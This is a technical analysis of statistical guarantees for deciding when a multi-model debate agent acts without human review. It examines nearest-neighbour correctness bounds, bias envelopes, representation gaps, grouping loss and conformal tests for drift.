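A nearest-neighbour estimate can be wrong because the neighbours were lucky or because they differ from the new case. As before, let $\hat q_k(u)$ be the neighbours' success rate, $\mu$ the average of their chances of being right, and $q(u)$ the local correctness. Then

$$\hat q_k(u)-q(u)=\underbrace{\hat q_k(u)-\mu}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{\mu-q(u)}_{\text{local bias}}.$$

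Sampling error shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{k}$, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds it for any $q$. Local bias usually grows with $k$, because the system has to search a larger radius to find more neighbours. Its size depends on how much $q$ changes within that radius, and no general inequality bounds that change.

### A pocket of bad answers

Suppose that debates with states very close to $u$ are right only 30% of the time, perhaps because this pattern of probabilities comes up mostly when the three models share a misconception. Everywhere around this pocket, answers are right 97% of the time. A new debate lands in the pocket, and of its 256 nearest neighbours, 40 are in the pocket and 216 are outside it. Their average chance of being right is

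$$\mu=\frac{40\times0.30+216\times0.97}{256}\approx0.865.$$

Subtracting the sampling penalty of 0.108, without correcting for bias, gives a lower bound of about 0.76 on the chance of being correct. The true chance is 0.30. With a 30% budget the threshold is 75%, so the system would act, and it would be wrong seven times in ten.

A larger neighbourhood makes this worse. The next table assumes that the same 40 cases are the nearest ones and that all the others are outside the pocket:

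| $k$ | Average chance of being right | Sampling penalty | Bound without bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 76.1% | 15.3 | 60.8% |
| 256 | 86.5% | 10.8 | 75.7% |
| 512 | 91.8% | 7.6 | 84.1% |

Keeping the highest of the three bounds is safe if all the envelopes are valid, but without envelopes the system picks the neighbourhood with the most bias. More calibration data would eventually help, since with 13 times as many cases, all 512 neighbours would come from the pocket.

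A pocket like this hardly affects the wrong-action rate. On MMLU-Pro the system searches about 3,325 past debates, so 40 cases are 1.2% of them, and acting on all such debates would add about 0.8 points to the rate. Wang and colleagues prove that a failed envelope raises their limit on wrong actions by at most the probability of failure, which is 1.2 points here. So the budget still roughly holds, but the claim about the state is off by more than 40 points.

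### Three kinds of envelope

The simplest envelope assumes that $q$ is *Lipschitz*, changing by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If the farthest neighbour is at distance $h$, each neighbour's chance of being right differs from $q(u)$ by at most $Lh$. Their average does too, so the envelope is $Lh$. Distances are in percentiles, with each coordinate running from 0 to 1. With $L=1$ and $h=0.03$, the envelope is 3 percentage points.

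The limit has to hold even where correctness changes fastest in the state space. If correctness falls from 97% to 30% over a distance of 0.01 at the edge of the pocket, $L$ must be at least 67. At a radius of 0.03, the envelope would then exceed 200 percentage points, and the system could never act there.

A *Hölder* limit replaces $Lh$ with $Ch^s$, where $s$ is between 0 and 1. With $C=1$, $s=1/2$ and the same radius, the envelope is about 17 points. For $s$ below 1, this limit allows rougher functions because $q$ can change faster over short distances, although Wang and colleagues describe it as suited to smoother ones.

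An operator can't read $L$ off pairs of marked cases. If one answer was right and another, at a distance of 0.001, was wrong, the apparent slope is 1,000, even if both had a 90% chance of being right. The default method therefore smooths the outcomes first:

1. Set aside a fifth of the calibration data, about 830 debates on MMLU-Pro.
2. Fit a smooth function $\tilde q$ to the outcomes. The log-odds of a right answer are the sum of one curve for the leading probability and one for the margin.
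3. For each radius $r$, find the largest difference in $\tilde q$ between any two of these debates that are within $r$ of each other.
4. For a new case, use the value for the radius that contains its $k$ neighbours.

The choice of smoother matters a lot. The researchers also tried isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never falls as the leading probability rises. Here are the results for MMLU-Pro with a 15% budget:

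| Smoother | Largest change within 0.05 | Largest change within 0.10 | Automation rate | Wrong-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curves (default) | 12.2 points | 23.8 points | 29.8% | 0.6% |
| Isotonic regression | 28.5 points | 37.2 points | 21.8% | 0.4% |

The changes are for the first round. Within a radius of 0.05, one envelope is more than twice as large as the other, although both come from the same outcomes. Wang and colleagues prefer the smooth curves because they give a tighter envelope and allow more automation, and they count both envelopes as valid because wrong actions stayed within the budget. But always acting would barely exceed that budget, so staying within it is weak evidence that either envelope is large enough. The tighter envelope is the wrong choice if the true changes are larger than 12.2 points.

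### The envelope where the system acts

Wang and colleagues also fixed $k$ in advance, again on MMLU-Pro with a 15% budget. The penalties below follow from their formula and are slightly smaller than in the standard version, because only four bounds have to hold at the same time instead of twelve.

| Fixed $k$ | Median envelope | Sampling penalty | Automation rate | Acted-on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
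| 128 | 5.4 | 13.8 | 0% | undefined |
| 256 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 2.9% | 98.8% |
| 512 | 12.0 | 6.9 | 33.2% | 97.9% |

For a typical question, the two corrections add up to 18 or 19 points whatever the value of $k$, far too much for a 90% threshold. With 512 neighbours, the system can act only if the envelope is at most 3.1 points, about a quarter of the median. The envelope depends only on the radius, so it is this small only where hundreds of past debates had almost the same state. The system therefore acts only where it assumes that correctness barely changes, which is also where a pocket would do the most damage.

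Removing the envelope raised automation on MMLU-Pro from 29.8% to 37.9% and barely changed the system's average accuracy on the questions it acted on, which was 97.7% without the envelope. The envelope mattered much more on MuSR with the 76% budget, where the system without it acted on every question and got 36% of them wrong.

### Why a smooth fit misses the pocket

If 40 cases from the pocket are in the four-fifths of the data that the system searches, about 10 are in the fifth that it uses for the envelope. Ten cases have little influence on a smooth curve fitted to 830. The fit has only eight knots (points where the curve can change shape) across the range of each coordinate, so it can't reproduce a dip much narrower than the gap between knots. It also adds the curves for the two coordinates, so a dip at one value of the leading probability lowers the fitted log-odds at every margin.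 The fit therefore can't represent a dip that occurs only at one combination of leading probability and margin.

The fitted function will therefore probably be nearly flat across the pocket. Suppose it changes by 3 points within the radius. The bound for 256 neighbours then falls from 76% to 73%, but a valid envelope would need to be at least 57 points. Doubling the envelope, as one of the paper's checks does, would lower the bound by only 3 more points.

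Wang and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the envelope to be large enough:

$$2\,\lVert q-\tilde q\rVert_\infty+2L_{\tilde q}\cdot O(m^{-1/D})\le0.$$

The first term is twice the largest error of the fitted function anywhere. The second allows for gaps between the $m$ cases used to measure how that function changes. Here $L_{\tilde q}$ is the function's steepest slope and $D$ is the number of coordinates. The paper concedes that the condition is "not guaranteed in finite samples", but this is too mild. Neither term can be negative, so the condition holds only if both are zero, which means the fitted function must match the truth exactly at every state. The envelope may still be large enough when the condition fails, but the condition gives no reason to expect that.

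They mention two safety margins, but only the first is real. A fit that follows noise will vary too much, which makes the envelope larger than necessary. The second is that their penalised curves vary less than the truth does, which makes the envelope too small.

$\delta$ is supposed to include the risk that the envelope is too small. If that risk is at most $\delta_\omega$, the operator can compute the sampling penalty with $\delta-\delta_\omega$ and keep the total risk at $\delta$. However, the default penalty uses the full 3%, which leaves nothing for the envelope. Reserving half for the envelope would raise the penalty for 512 neighbours only from 7.6 to 8.1 points, but nobody can calculate $\delta_\omega$ without assuming something about how smooth $q$ is.

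### Why the data can't settle how smooth correctness is

Ideally the operator would learn the smoothness of $q$ from the data and set the envelope to match. Statisticians who study this problem for curves in general call a confidence interval *honest* if it has the stated coverage for every curve in the class the user assumes, and *adaptive* if it also gets shorter when the true curve is smoother than the class requires.

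Low (1997), in *On nonparametric confidence intervals*, proved that the two goals conflict when one estimates a probability density at a single point. If the user assumes only that the density has $s$ derivatives, with a fixed limit on the last one, the average length of an honest interval can't shrink faster than $n^{-s/(2s+1)}$. This holds even if the true density is much smoother, provided its value at the point isn't close to zero. An interval whose width the user fixes before seeing the data achieves the same rate. A user who assumes one derivative is therefore limited to $n^{-1/3}$, even when the density has two derivatives and assuming both would allow $n^{-2/5}$.

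Genovese and Wasserman, in *Adaptive Confidence Bands*, extend this result to regression, which estimates a curve from noisy measurements. They study bands that must contain the whole curve at the measured points. For curves with slope at most $L$ and normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average width of an honest band is at least about

$$\left(\frac{L\sigma^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln n}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

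This minimum width applies to every curve in the class, including a flat one. Allowing slopes eight times as steep doubles it, whatever the data look like. With no limit on the slope, the width doesn't shrink as data accumulate. Genovese and Wasserman conclude that the greatest roughness one is willing to assume determines the width and, because such assumptions are hard to check, call the widths "essentially arbitrary".

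These theorems don't directly cover answers marked right or wrong, but the same argument applies. *An Adaptation Theory for Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* (Cai and Low, 2004) derives lower limits on interval length by comparing two curves that the data can hardly distinguish, much as the earlier impossibility proofs compared two worlds. Suppose the agent's answers could be right only 30% of the time in a pocket around the new case, and the pocket would be so small that there is only a 10% chance that any calibration case falls in it. A lower bound on the agent's accuracy at the new case that is valid 97% of the time must then be at most 30% at least 87% of the time, even if there is no pocket and answers are right 97% of the time at every state.

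A smoothness limit helps because it rules out small, deep dips. If the slope is at most 5, a drop of 67 points takes a distance of at least 0.13, so the dip must extend at least that far from its lowest point in every direction. About 190 of 3,325 evenly spread calibration cases would fall in it, enough to notice. If the slope can be 67, the dip may contain only one case.

The fitted function may still be good. Genovese and Wasserman point out that estimators can adapt to unknown smoothness and get close to the true curve, but the user can't prove how close they are.

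There are some ways around the problem, but each needs an assumption or a weaker claim. *Adaptive confidence bands in the nonparametric fixed design regression model* (2012) proves that honest adaptive bands exist if the user excludes rough curves that are too close to smooth ones for the data to distinguish. Here that would mean assuming there are no hidden pockets. Genovese and Wasserman instead let the band cover a simplified version of the curve when the true one has isolated spikes. The equivalent for an agent would be a guarantee about $\mu$, the average over the neighbours, and this guarantee would need no envelope. In the pocket example, it would be badly misleading about the new case even though it was correct about the neighbourhood.

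The most promising exception is a restriction on the curve's shape. According to Low's abstract, adaptive intervals can achieve better rates under such restrictions, and Cai and Low identify cases where these intervals do as well as if the user had known the smoothness in advance. For an agent, a natural restriction is that a higher leading probability never makes the answer less likely to be right. If the state is the leading probability alone, the operator could choose neighbours only from past cases with the same or a lower leading probability. Their average chance of being right can't exceed that of the new case, so the bound needs no envelope. Wang and colleagues don't try this, although isotonic regression makes the same assumption. A misconception that all three models hold confidently could break the assumption, but the operator doesn't have to guess a slope.

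### Dimension and sample size

Even if $q$ is smooth, the neighbours must be close for the envelope to be small, and this gets much harder as the state gains coordinates. If $n$ states are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube that holds $k$ of them has sides of length about $(k/n)^{1/D}$. The next table uses $n=5{,}319$ and $k=256$:

| Coordinates $D$ | Side of the smaller cube | Marked cases needed to halve the slack |
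|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 16 times as many |
| 10 | 0.74 | 4,096 times as many |
| 50 | 0.94 | $4.5\times10^{15}$ times as many |

With 50 coordinates, the "nearest" 256 cases stretch across 94% of each coordinate's range, so they aren't near in any useful sense.

The slack in the last column is the gap between the true local correctness and the lower bound. To halve it, the operator must halve both the sampling penalty and the radius. Halving the penalty takes four times as many neighbours, and halving the radius makes the neighbours' share of the data $2^D$ times smaller. The calibration set must therefore grow by a factor of $4\times2^D=2^{2+D}$. Extra numbers in the state may capture more of the run, but they also increase this factor.

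States are rarely spread evenly, which can bring neighbours closer to the case at hand. In the experiment with 5,319 cases, the median radius was 0.029, whereas reaching 256 neighbours would take a radius of about 0.12 if states were evenly spread. The radius is probably smaller because the leading probability and the margin tend to rise together, so most states lie close to a single curve.

Automation on MMLU-Pro collapsed suddenly when Wang and colleagues shrank the pool of possible neighbours, as the full results for a 15% budget show:

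| Cases searched | Median radius | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,319 | 0.029 | 26.8% |
| 2,659 | 0.036 | 23.9% |
| 1,329 | 0.045 | 0.1% |

The main experiments had about 3,325 cases, fewer than the first row, yet their automation rate was higher, at 29.8%, so a difference of three points may mean little. Halving the data once made little difference to automation, but halving it again stopped nearly all of it. The researchers attribute this to the radius, which they expect to grow by a factor of 1.4 with each halving. But the median radius grew by a factor of only about 1.25 each time, and steady growth doesn't by itself explain the sudden drop.

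The size of the neighbourhood probably explains more. The system can act at this budget only if at least 97.7% of its 512 neighbours were right, and those 512 make up 39% of the 1,329 cases it can search. When the researchers lowered the threshold slightly in another test, the system acted on 39% of questions and was right on 97.6% of them. If the best 39% of past debates are about as reliable, even the most reliable neighbourhood would just miss the required 97.7%.

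## What the agent's state leaves out

A valid bias envelope allows for differences between the neighbours' states and the new case's state, but not for other differences between runs that have the same state. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked to name a winner of the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics and alternates between Martin Perl and Frederick Reines, who are both correct answers. Methods that measure agreement among samples can't distinguish this from alternating between a right answer and a wrong one.

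Suppose that an agent's state contains only vote shares, and that nine in ten runs with an even split are between two right answers. The rest are between a right answer and a wrong one, so the agent's pick is right half the time. Local correctness is then

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 95\%.$$

A probability of 95% is correct for someone who sees only the vote shares, but someone who knew which kind of run it was would say 100% or 50%. The *representation gap* is the probability of a correct answer given the state minus the probability given the full history of the run. For runs that include a wrong answer, the gap is 95 − 50 = 45 points.

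### The one-sided assumption

Wang and colleagues assume a limit $\varepsilon$ on this gap. Write $\mathcal F_t$ for the history of the debate up to round $t$. For every history whose state $u$ has local correctness $q_t(u) \ge 1-\alpha$, they assume

$$q_t(u) - \Pr(\text{the answer is right} \mid \mathcal F_t) \le \varepsilon.$$

The limit is one-sided because an answer that is more reliable than its state suggests can't add to the wrong actions. It covers only states where local correctness reaches the threshold because the system never acts in other states when the bounds are valid.

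Taken literally, the assumption is very strong. A debate's transcript normally reveals the question, and each multiple-choice question has one right answer, so the probability that the current answer is right, given the transcript, is either 1 or 0. A wrong answer in a state with 98% local correctness therefore has a gap of 98 points. With $\varepsilon = 2\%$, the assumption rules out any wrong answers in the states where the system should act. But 2% of the system's actions on MMLU-Pro were wrong at the 15% budget. The assumption could hold only if each of those errors came from a state below the threshold, where the bound had failed.

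Fortunately, the proof needs much less. The system can act in round $t$ only on runs that it didn't stop earlier, so it's enough that

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{state } u,\ \text{still running in round } t) \ge q_t(u) - \varepsilon.$$

This compares the average over runs still going with the average over all runs that would reach the state if none stopped early. Individual runs can differ from either average by any amount.

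### Why early stopping matters

If the system can act only in one fixed round, such as the fourth, every run is still going and the two averages are the same. The decision depends only on the state and the calibration data, so with a given calibration set the system acts on all runs with state $u$ or on none of them. When it acts, the share of wrong answers is $1-q(u)$, which is at most $\alpha$ if the bounds are valid. Therefore

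$$\Pr(\text{acts and is wrong}) \le \delta + \alpha,$$

and the budget needs no reserve for the representation gap. In the Nobel Prize example, acting on every even split gives 5% errors, as the state predicts. All those errors fall on the runs that include a wrong answer, so the average may be little comfort to the people who asked those questions.

This argument fails with early stopping because the system stops some new runs before later rounds, but the operator ran every calibration debate to the end. Suppose $\alpha = 10\%$, there are two rounds, and the calibration set is so large that sampling error is negligible.

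Half the cases reach a state in round 1 where 90% of answers are right, so the system acts on them and gets 10% wrong. Had they continued, 99% would have been right in round 2. The other half are less certain in round 1 and continue. In round 2 they reach a state where 81% of them are right, and the first half would have reached that same state. The calibration runs therefore show

$$\frac{99\% + 81\%}{2} = 90\%$$

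correctness there, and the system acts. But the only new runs that get this far are from the second half, so the total error is

$$0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 19\% = 14.5\%.$$

Local correctness is exactly 90% at both states, as the calibration data show, but the system's error rate is 4.5 percentage points above $\alpha$. $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least 9 points to cover this case.

### The guarantee without a limit on the gap

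Without any assumption about the gap, one can still apply the fixed-round argument to each round separately. If the bounds are valid, the probability that a run passes the threshold in a given round and its answer is wrong is at most $\alpha$. A wrong action must be one of these $T$ events, so

$$\Pr(\text{acts and is wrong}) \le \delta + T\alpha.$$

This limit is nearly the best possible. Suppose again that $\alpha = 10\%$ and there are two rounds. In round 1, 90% of runs stop, and 10% of their answers are wrong, though a second round would have corrected all of these errors. The other 10% of runs continue and are always wrong in round 2, but their state there is the same as the stopped runs would have had. In calibration, 90% of answers at that state are correct, so the system acts. Its errors are 9% of all runs in round 1 and 10% in round 2, for a total of 19%, just below the limit of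 20%.

For a 15% budget with four rounds and $\delta = 3\%$, this version of the guarantee requires

$$\alpha = \frac{0.15-0.03}{4} = 0.03,$$

or a threshold of 97%. That is above the 92.4% ceiling on the bound, so the system would never act. The smallest budget that allows any action would be about 34%, compared with 12.7% under the default settings.

A cheaper way to avoid the assumption is to wait until the last round. At the 15% budget, Wang and colleagues' version that decides only after round four did almost as well as the version with early stopping:

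| | MMLU-Pro: automation | Accuracy | Rounds | BIG-Bench Hard: automation | Accuracy | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 29.8% | 98.0% | 3.5 | 74.9% | 98.5% | 2.5 |
| Last round only | 29.3% | 97.9% | 4 | 74.7% | 98.3% | 4 |

The last-round version still reserved 2 percentage points for a gap that can't affect its guarantee. Without that reserve, its threshold would be 88% instead of 90%, and only three bounds would have to hold at once instead of twelve. It would then probably act more often than the early-stopping version, with one fewer assumption, but it would take half a round more per question on MMLU-Pro and one and a half more on BIG-Bench Hard.

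The two versions had similar accuracy, which is also some evidence that early stopping did little harm on these benchmarks. If the remaining runs had been much less reliable than their states suggested, the early-stopping version should have made more mistakes.

An operator who needs early stopping could instead apply it to the calibration runs too. In round 2, the system would search only past runs that the round-1 rule would have continued. In the 14.5% example, 81% of those runs would be correct, and the system would correctly defer. The limit on wrong actions is then $\delta+\alpha$ again, without a reserve for the gap. However, each round's rule depends on the outcomes of the runs used to build it, so each round needs its own part of the calibration data. Late rounds may also have few runs left.

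Including all the earlier states in the current state also works, because the state then determines whether the run would have stopped. But by round four this state has eight coordinates, and halving the slack in the bound would take 1,024 times as many calibration cases, compared with 16 times as many for two coordinates.

### Grouping loss

In research on calibration, the variation in correctness among answers with the same confidence score is called *grouping loss*. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use a decomposition that Kull and Flach published in 2015. Let $S$ be the score, $Q$ the answer's own probability of being right, and $C$ the average of $Q$ over all answers with that score. With $Y=1$ for a right answer, the Brier score splits into

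$$\mathbb E(S-Y)^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb E(S-C)^2}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E(C-Q)^2}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E\,Q(1-Q)}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

Recalibration replaces $S$ with an estimate of $C$, which reduces the first term but doesn't affect the spread of $Q$ around $C$. Barber's blur measures the same spread without squaring it.

Grouping loss is hard to measure because the marks don't reveal $Q$. The steady and erratic agents are both right 70% of the time, but the steady agent has a 70% chance of being right on every query, while the erratic agent's chance is always 0 or 1. If both state 70% confidence, both have a Brier score of 0.21, which is all irreducible loss for the steady agent and all grouping loss for the erratic one.

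Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take answers with similar scores, use a decision tree to divide them into regions of the model's internal representation, and measure the success rate in each region on separate data. If answers with a score of 70% are split evenly between two regions, with success rates of 60% and 80%, the grouping loss at that score is at least $0.1^2 = 0.01$. They also subtract the spread that sampling noise and the grouping of similar scores would produce. The estimate misses any differences within a region, so a low estimate doesn't show that the grouping loss is low.

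They tested 15 image classifiers on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss, even after recalibration. One of them, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated on average after recalibration but strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

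The language model BART showed the same pattern. The researchers trained it to recognise five topics in questions from Yahoo Answers, and found grouping loss on five new topics but no evidence of it on the original five. Calibrating an agent on unfamiliar queries may therefore correct its average confidence but still leave large differences in accuracy between queries with the same score.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, measured grouping loss in models that generate answers. They asked the models roughly 30,000 questions about people's birth years, the founders of businesses and the composers of pieces of music. They took confidence either from the probability the model stated or from the consistency of repeated samples. Mistral-7B's consistency scores for birth years were well calibrated overall and for American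 and French people, but very poorly calibrated for almost all Indian and Chinese people. If the agent's state contains only the confidence score, questions about a French person and an Indian person can share a state even when their chances of being answered correctly are very different.

The table below converts the paper's estimates into typical distances, in percentage points, between a group's success rate and the average at the same confidence. These are the results *after* ordinary recalibration. (The conversion assumes that the paper adds the squared errors for "right" and "wrong", since its Brier scores go as high as 1.6.)

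| Model and source of confidence | Birth years | Founders | Composers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, stated | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B, stated | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| LLaMA-7B, repeated samples | 6 | 6 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B, repeated samples | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Most of these distances are well above the 2 points that Wang and colleagues reserve, but the two aren't directly comparable. The reserve applies only to states with high local correctness, where there is less room for variation and what matters is the average over runs that are still going. The models in the table are also small and old, so the figures for current models could be quite different.

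Chen and colleagues reduce grouping loss by using a decision tree to sort questions into eight groups, based on the model's internal representation of each question, and recalibrating each group separately. For Mistral-7B's stated confidence about composers, this cut the typical distance from 21 points to 7. The method had no advantage on open-ended questions, such as why the sky is blue.

More recent work on reasoning models also suggests that short summaries lose information. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares a learned estimator, which reads the whole sequence of confidence values in a reasoning trace, with a summary of averages over groups of tokens. On two mathematics benchmarks and MMLU, the summary captured only part of the information about whether the answer was right, and its performance fell and then rose as the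 groups grew. The comparison shows that two traces with the same summary can differ in ways that help predict correctness, though it doesn't measure grouping loss.

### Adding features to the state

A richer state can reduce the representation gap but makes close neighbours harder to find. Wang and colleagues describe the two extremes. Using the full transcript as the state removes the gap, but then no past run is close enough to be useful. If every run has the same state, there is no local bias, but the state can't be used to tell which answers to trust. On MMLU-Pro, local correctness after the last round would then be 84% for every question, so the system would have to act on all of them or none.

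They also tried states with one to four features at the 15% budget:

| State | MMLU-Pro automation | BIG-Bench Hard automation |
|---|---|---|
| Leading probability | 30.7% | 75.5% |
| Adding the margin (default) | 29.8% | 74.9% |
| Adding the second-highest probability | 28.3% | 73.7% |
| Adding the entropy | 26.5% | 70.2% |

Automation falls with each added feature, while wrong actions on MMLU-Pro fall only from 0.7% to 0.5% of all cases. But this experiment mostly shows the drawbacks of extra features and hardly tests their benefits. The margin is the leading probability minus the second-highest, so the third feature follows exactly from the first two. The paper acknowledges that the entropy is also largely redundant. The leading probability alone gives slightly more automation than the default state.

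Features drawn from other parts of the run could be more useful. Wang and colleagues mention disagreement among the models and the stability of the leading answer, but this experiment includes neither. The model's judgement of whether a particular answer is true could also be a feature. In the study of questions with several right answers, a confidence score based on such judgements stayed between 87% and 88% whether a question had one right answer or six, so it could help distinguish a split between two right answers from a split that includes a wrong one.

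### Reserving more for the gap

If an operator can't improve the state, the remaining option is a larger $\varepsilon$, which raises the threshold for acting. Wang and colleagues varied it at the 15% budget with $\delta = 3\%$:

| Reserve $\varepsilon$ | Threshold | MMLU-Pro automation | BIG-Bench Hard automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 39.1% | 77.7% |
| 1 point | 89% | 34.5% | 76.6% |
| 2 points (default) | 90% | 29.8% | 74.9% |
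| 3 points | 91% | 8.7% | 70.2% |
| 5 points | 93% | 0% | 0% |

If an operator reserves 5 points, the threshold is above the 92.4% ceiling, so the system cannot act autonomously on any benchmark. The most the operator could reserve at this budget is about 4.4 points, and the system would then act only where nearly all 512 neighbours were right and the bias envelope was close to zero.

Reducing $\delta$ makes some room for a larger reserve. With $\delta = 1\%$ and a 5-point reserve, the system acted on 2.4% of MMLU-Pro questions and 20.0% of BIG-Bench Hard questions. With the default 2-point reserve, lowering $\delta$ from 3% to 1% raised automation on MMLU-Pro from 29.8% to 35.7%. This increase contradicts the paper's statement that a smaller $\delta$ reduces automation. Automation rises because the lower $\delta$ frees 2 points of the budget for $\alpha$ and increases the sampling penalty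 for 512 neighbours by only 0.7 points.

The 2-point default is a design choice, and the calibration procedure doesn't estimate it. To cover the 9-point gap in the early-stopping example, an operator would need a budget of at least 18.3%, even with $\delta = 1\%$.

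## Tests of the assumptions and what they can detect

Data can sometimes prove that exchangeability fails or that a bias envelope is too small, but they can't prove that either assumption holds. If a test finds a violation, the operator has a reason to distrust the guarantee. A pass is reassuring only if the test had high power, meaning that it would probably have detected a violation if there were one.

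### How many marked cases a test needs

Suppose a method promises 90% coverage but delivers 85% after deployment. The operator marks $n$ new cases and rejects the promise if coverage among them is so low that it would have had at most a 5% chance at a true rate of 90%. For an 80% chance of noticing the shortfall, the operator needs

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.90\times0.10}+0.842\sqrt{0.85\times0.15}}{0.90-0.85}\right)^2 \approx 250.$$

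(The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution, for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power.) Smaller shortfalls take many more cases, and testing a small group takes a lot of traffic:

| True coverage | Marked cases needed | Total queries, if the group is 2% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70 | 3,500 |
| 85% | 250 | 12,500 |
| 88% | 1,500 | 75,000 |
| 89% | 5,700 | 285,000 |

In the second row, 12,500 queries have to arrive whether or not the operator can recognise the group in advance. If the operator can, only 250 of them need marks. Otherwise, a reviewer has to look at all 12,500 to find the ones that belong to the group.

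Mouzouni suggests 50 to 100 human checks per agent. If the true rate were 85%, an exact version of this test would reject the 90% guarantee about 43% of the time with 100 checks and 21% with 50.

Testing many groups further increases the number of marked cases each group needs. With 20 groups and a 5% test for each, the operator should expect one false alarm even if nothing is wrong. Dividing the 5% among the groups prevents this, but each group then needs about 520 marked cases instead of 250.

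A shortfall also doesn't always show that exchangeability fails. It can come from an unlucky calibration set or from questions for which the agent never samples a correct answer. Mouzouni presents such questions as the only cause, but drift can also produce a shortfall, so the operator should count these questions before attributing a shortfall to them.

### Exchangeability

The usual test starts with a *conformal p-value*, which measures how unusual a new case's score is. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, define it as

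$$p=\frac{\#\{i: S_i>S_{n+1}\}+u\cdot\#\{i:S_i=S_{n+1}\}}{n+1},$$

where the counts run over all $n+1$ cases, including the new one, and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If 4 of 99 calibration scores are higher than the new score and none ties with it, the p-value is between 4% and 5%. Under exchangeability, it's equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With the nonconformity score of the right answer, a run of small p-values means that right answers fit the model's output worse than they used to.

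A single small p-value is weak evidence, since 5% of p-values fall below 0.05 even when the assumptions hold. A *conformal test martingale* combines many p-values by treating them as a series of bets. A bettor starts with one unit of money and multiplies it by $h(p)$ after each case, where $h$ averages to 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. If the p-values are uniform, the bettor can't profit on average, and Ville's inequality says the chance that the money ever reaches $c$ units is at most $1/c$. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. If the operator instead repeated an ordinary 5% test every day, the chance of a false alarm would keep growing.

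For example, a bet could multiply the money by 1.5 when $p\le0.1$ and by 0.944 otherwise. If a change raises the share of these small p-values from 10% to 15%, the money typically grows by 1.2% per case and takes about 245 marked cases to reach 20. This is close to the 250 cases in the fixed-size test, but the bet is ideal for this particular change. An operator who doesn't know what change to expect has to spread the money over several bets. Prinster and colleagues spread it over one bet on small p-values, one on large p-values and one that never gains or loses.

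The bettor must also bet on the p-values, not the raw cases. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that under exchangeability, any martingale based on the full data sequence is constant, so it can't detect anything. The p-values must be independent too, so each new case must join the comparison set after it gets its p-value. If the operator keeps comparing new cases with the same 99 scores, an unlucky calibration set shifts every p-value in the same direction, and the bettor's wealth can grow large even though nothing has changed.

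The bettor also loses money when nothing is wrong. In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), the martingales always lose capital on shuffled data, which are exchangeable by construction. With the example bet, the money typically falls to 0.01 units after about 420 ordinary cases, and a later change then takes about 620 marked cases to trigger the alarm instead of 245. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews alternatives such as a conformal version of CUSUM, which in effect resets the money to one unit whenever it falls below that. These procedures limit how often false alarms occur, but not the chance of ever having one.

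An alarm shows that the scores have changed, but the change may be harmless. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a sepsis prediction model that may do just as well if patients become somewhat younger, but would become unreliable if a new microbe appeared that was especially severe in children. They therefore reweight the calibration cases to allow for mild changes in the inputs, and run a second martingale on the inputs alone. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, as it would after an update to an agent's model. If both raise an alarm, the inputs may have moved beyond what the calibration set can represent. The weighted test assumes that the estimated weights are accurate, so bad weights can also cause an alarm.

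The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the assumptions hold. If coverage falls from 90% to zero in a group that makes up 2% of traffic, the overall miss rate rises only from 10% to 11.8%. Even the best bet on this change would need about 1,750 marked cases to reach 20 units. The marked cases must also be a random sample of all cases, including those on which the agent acts.

A classifier can test for changes in the inputs without marks. The operator mixes equal numbers of calibration and deployment queries, trains a classifier on some of them to tell the two groups apart, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the queries haven't changed, the classifier can beat 50% only by luck, and with 400 held-out queries an accuracy above about 54% is significant at the 5% level. A significant result shows that the queries differ, but a new date format in the prompt is enough to cause one.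 The test can't detect a model update that leaves the queries unchanged. Adding the agent's confidence to the classifier's inputs would catch many such updates and still require no marks.

The classifier can easily miss changes in rare groups. If hard queries grow from 2% to 4% of traffic and nothing else changes, no classifier can be right more than 51% of the time. An operator who already suspects a change in that group can directly compare its share of traffic in the two periods, which takes about 900 queries from each.

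### Conditional coverage

The simplest test of conditional coverage computes coverage separately for each group in held-out data. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes a common summary, the *coverage gap*, which is the average absolute difference between each group's coverage and the target. It's biased upwards in small samples. With 50 cases per group and a true coverage of exactly 90% in every group, the coverage gap still averages about 3.3 points. The bias is larger if only the worst group is reported, because the worst of 20 such groups would typically show 82% coverage by chance.

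Gao, Wang and Yu's *Distribution-Free Uncertainty for Continuous Agent Evaluation* forecasts agents' quality scores. It describes coverage for individual agents as "well-concentrated" around the 80% target because 90% of the agents had coverage between 72% and 90%. With 100 independent forecasts per agent, chance alone would produce a range of about 73% to 87%, but with thousands per agent, a range as wide as the one observed would reveal real differences between agents.

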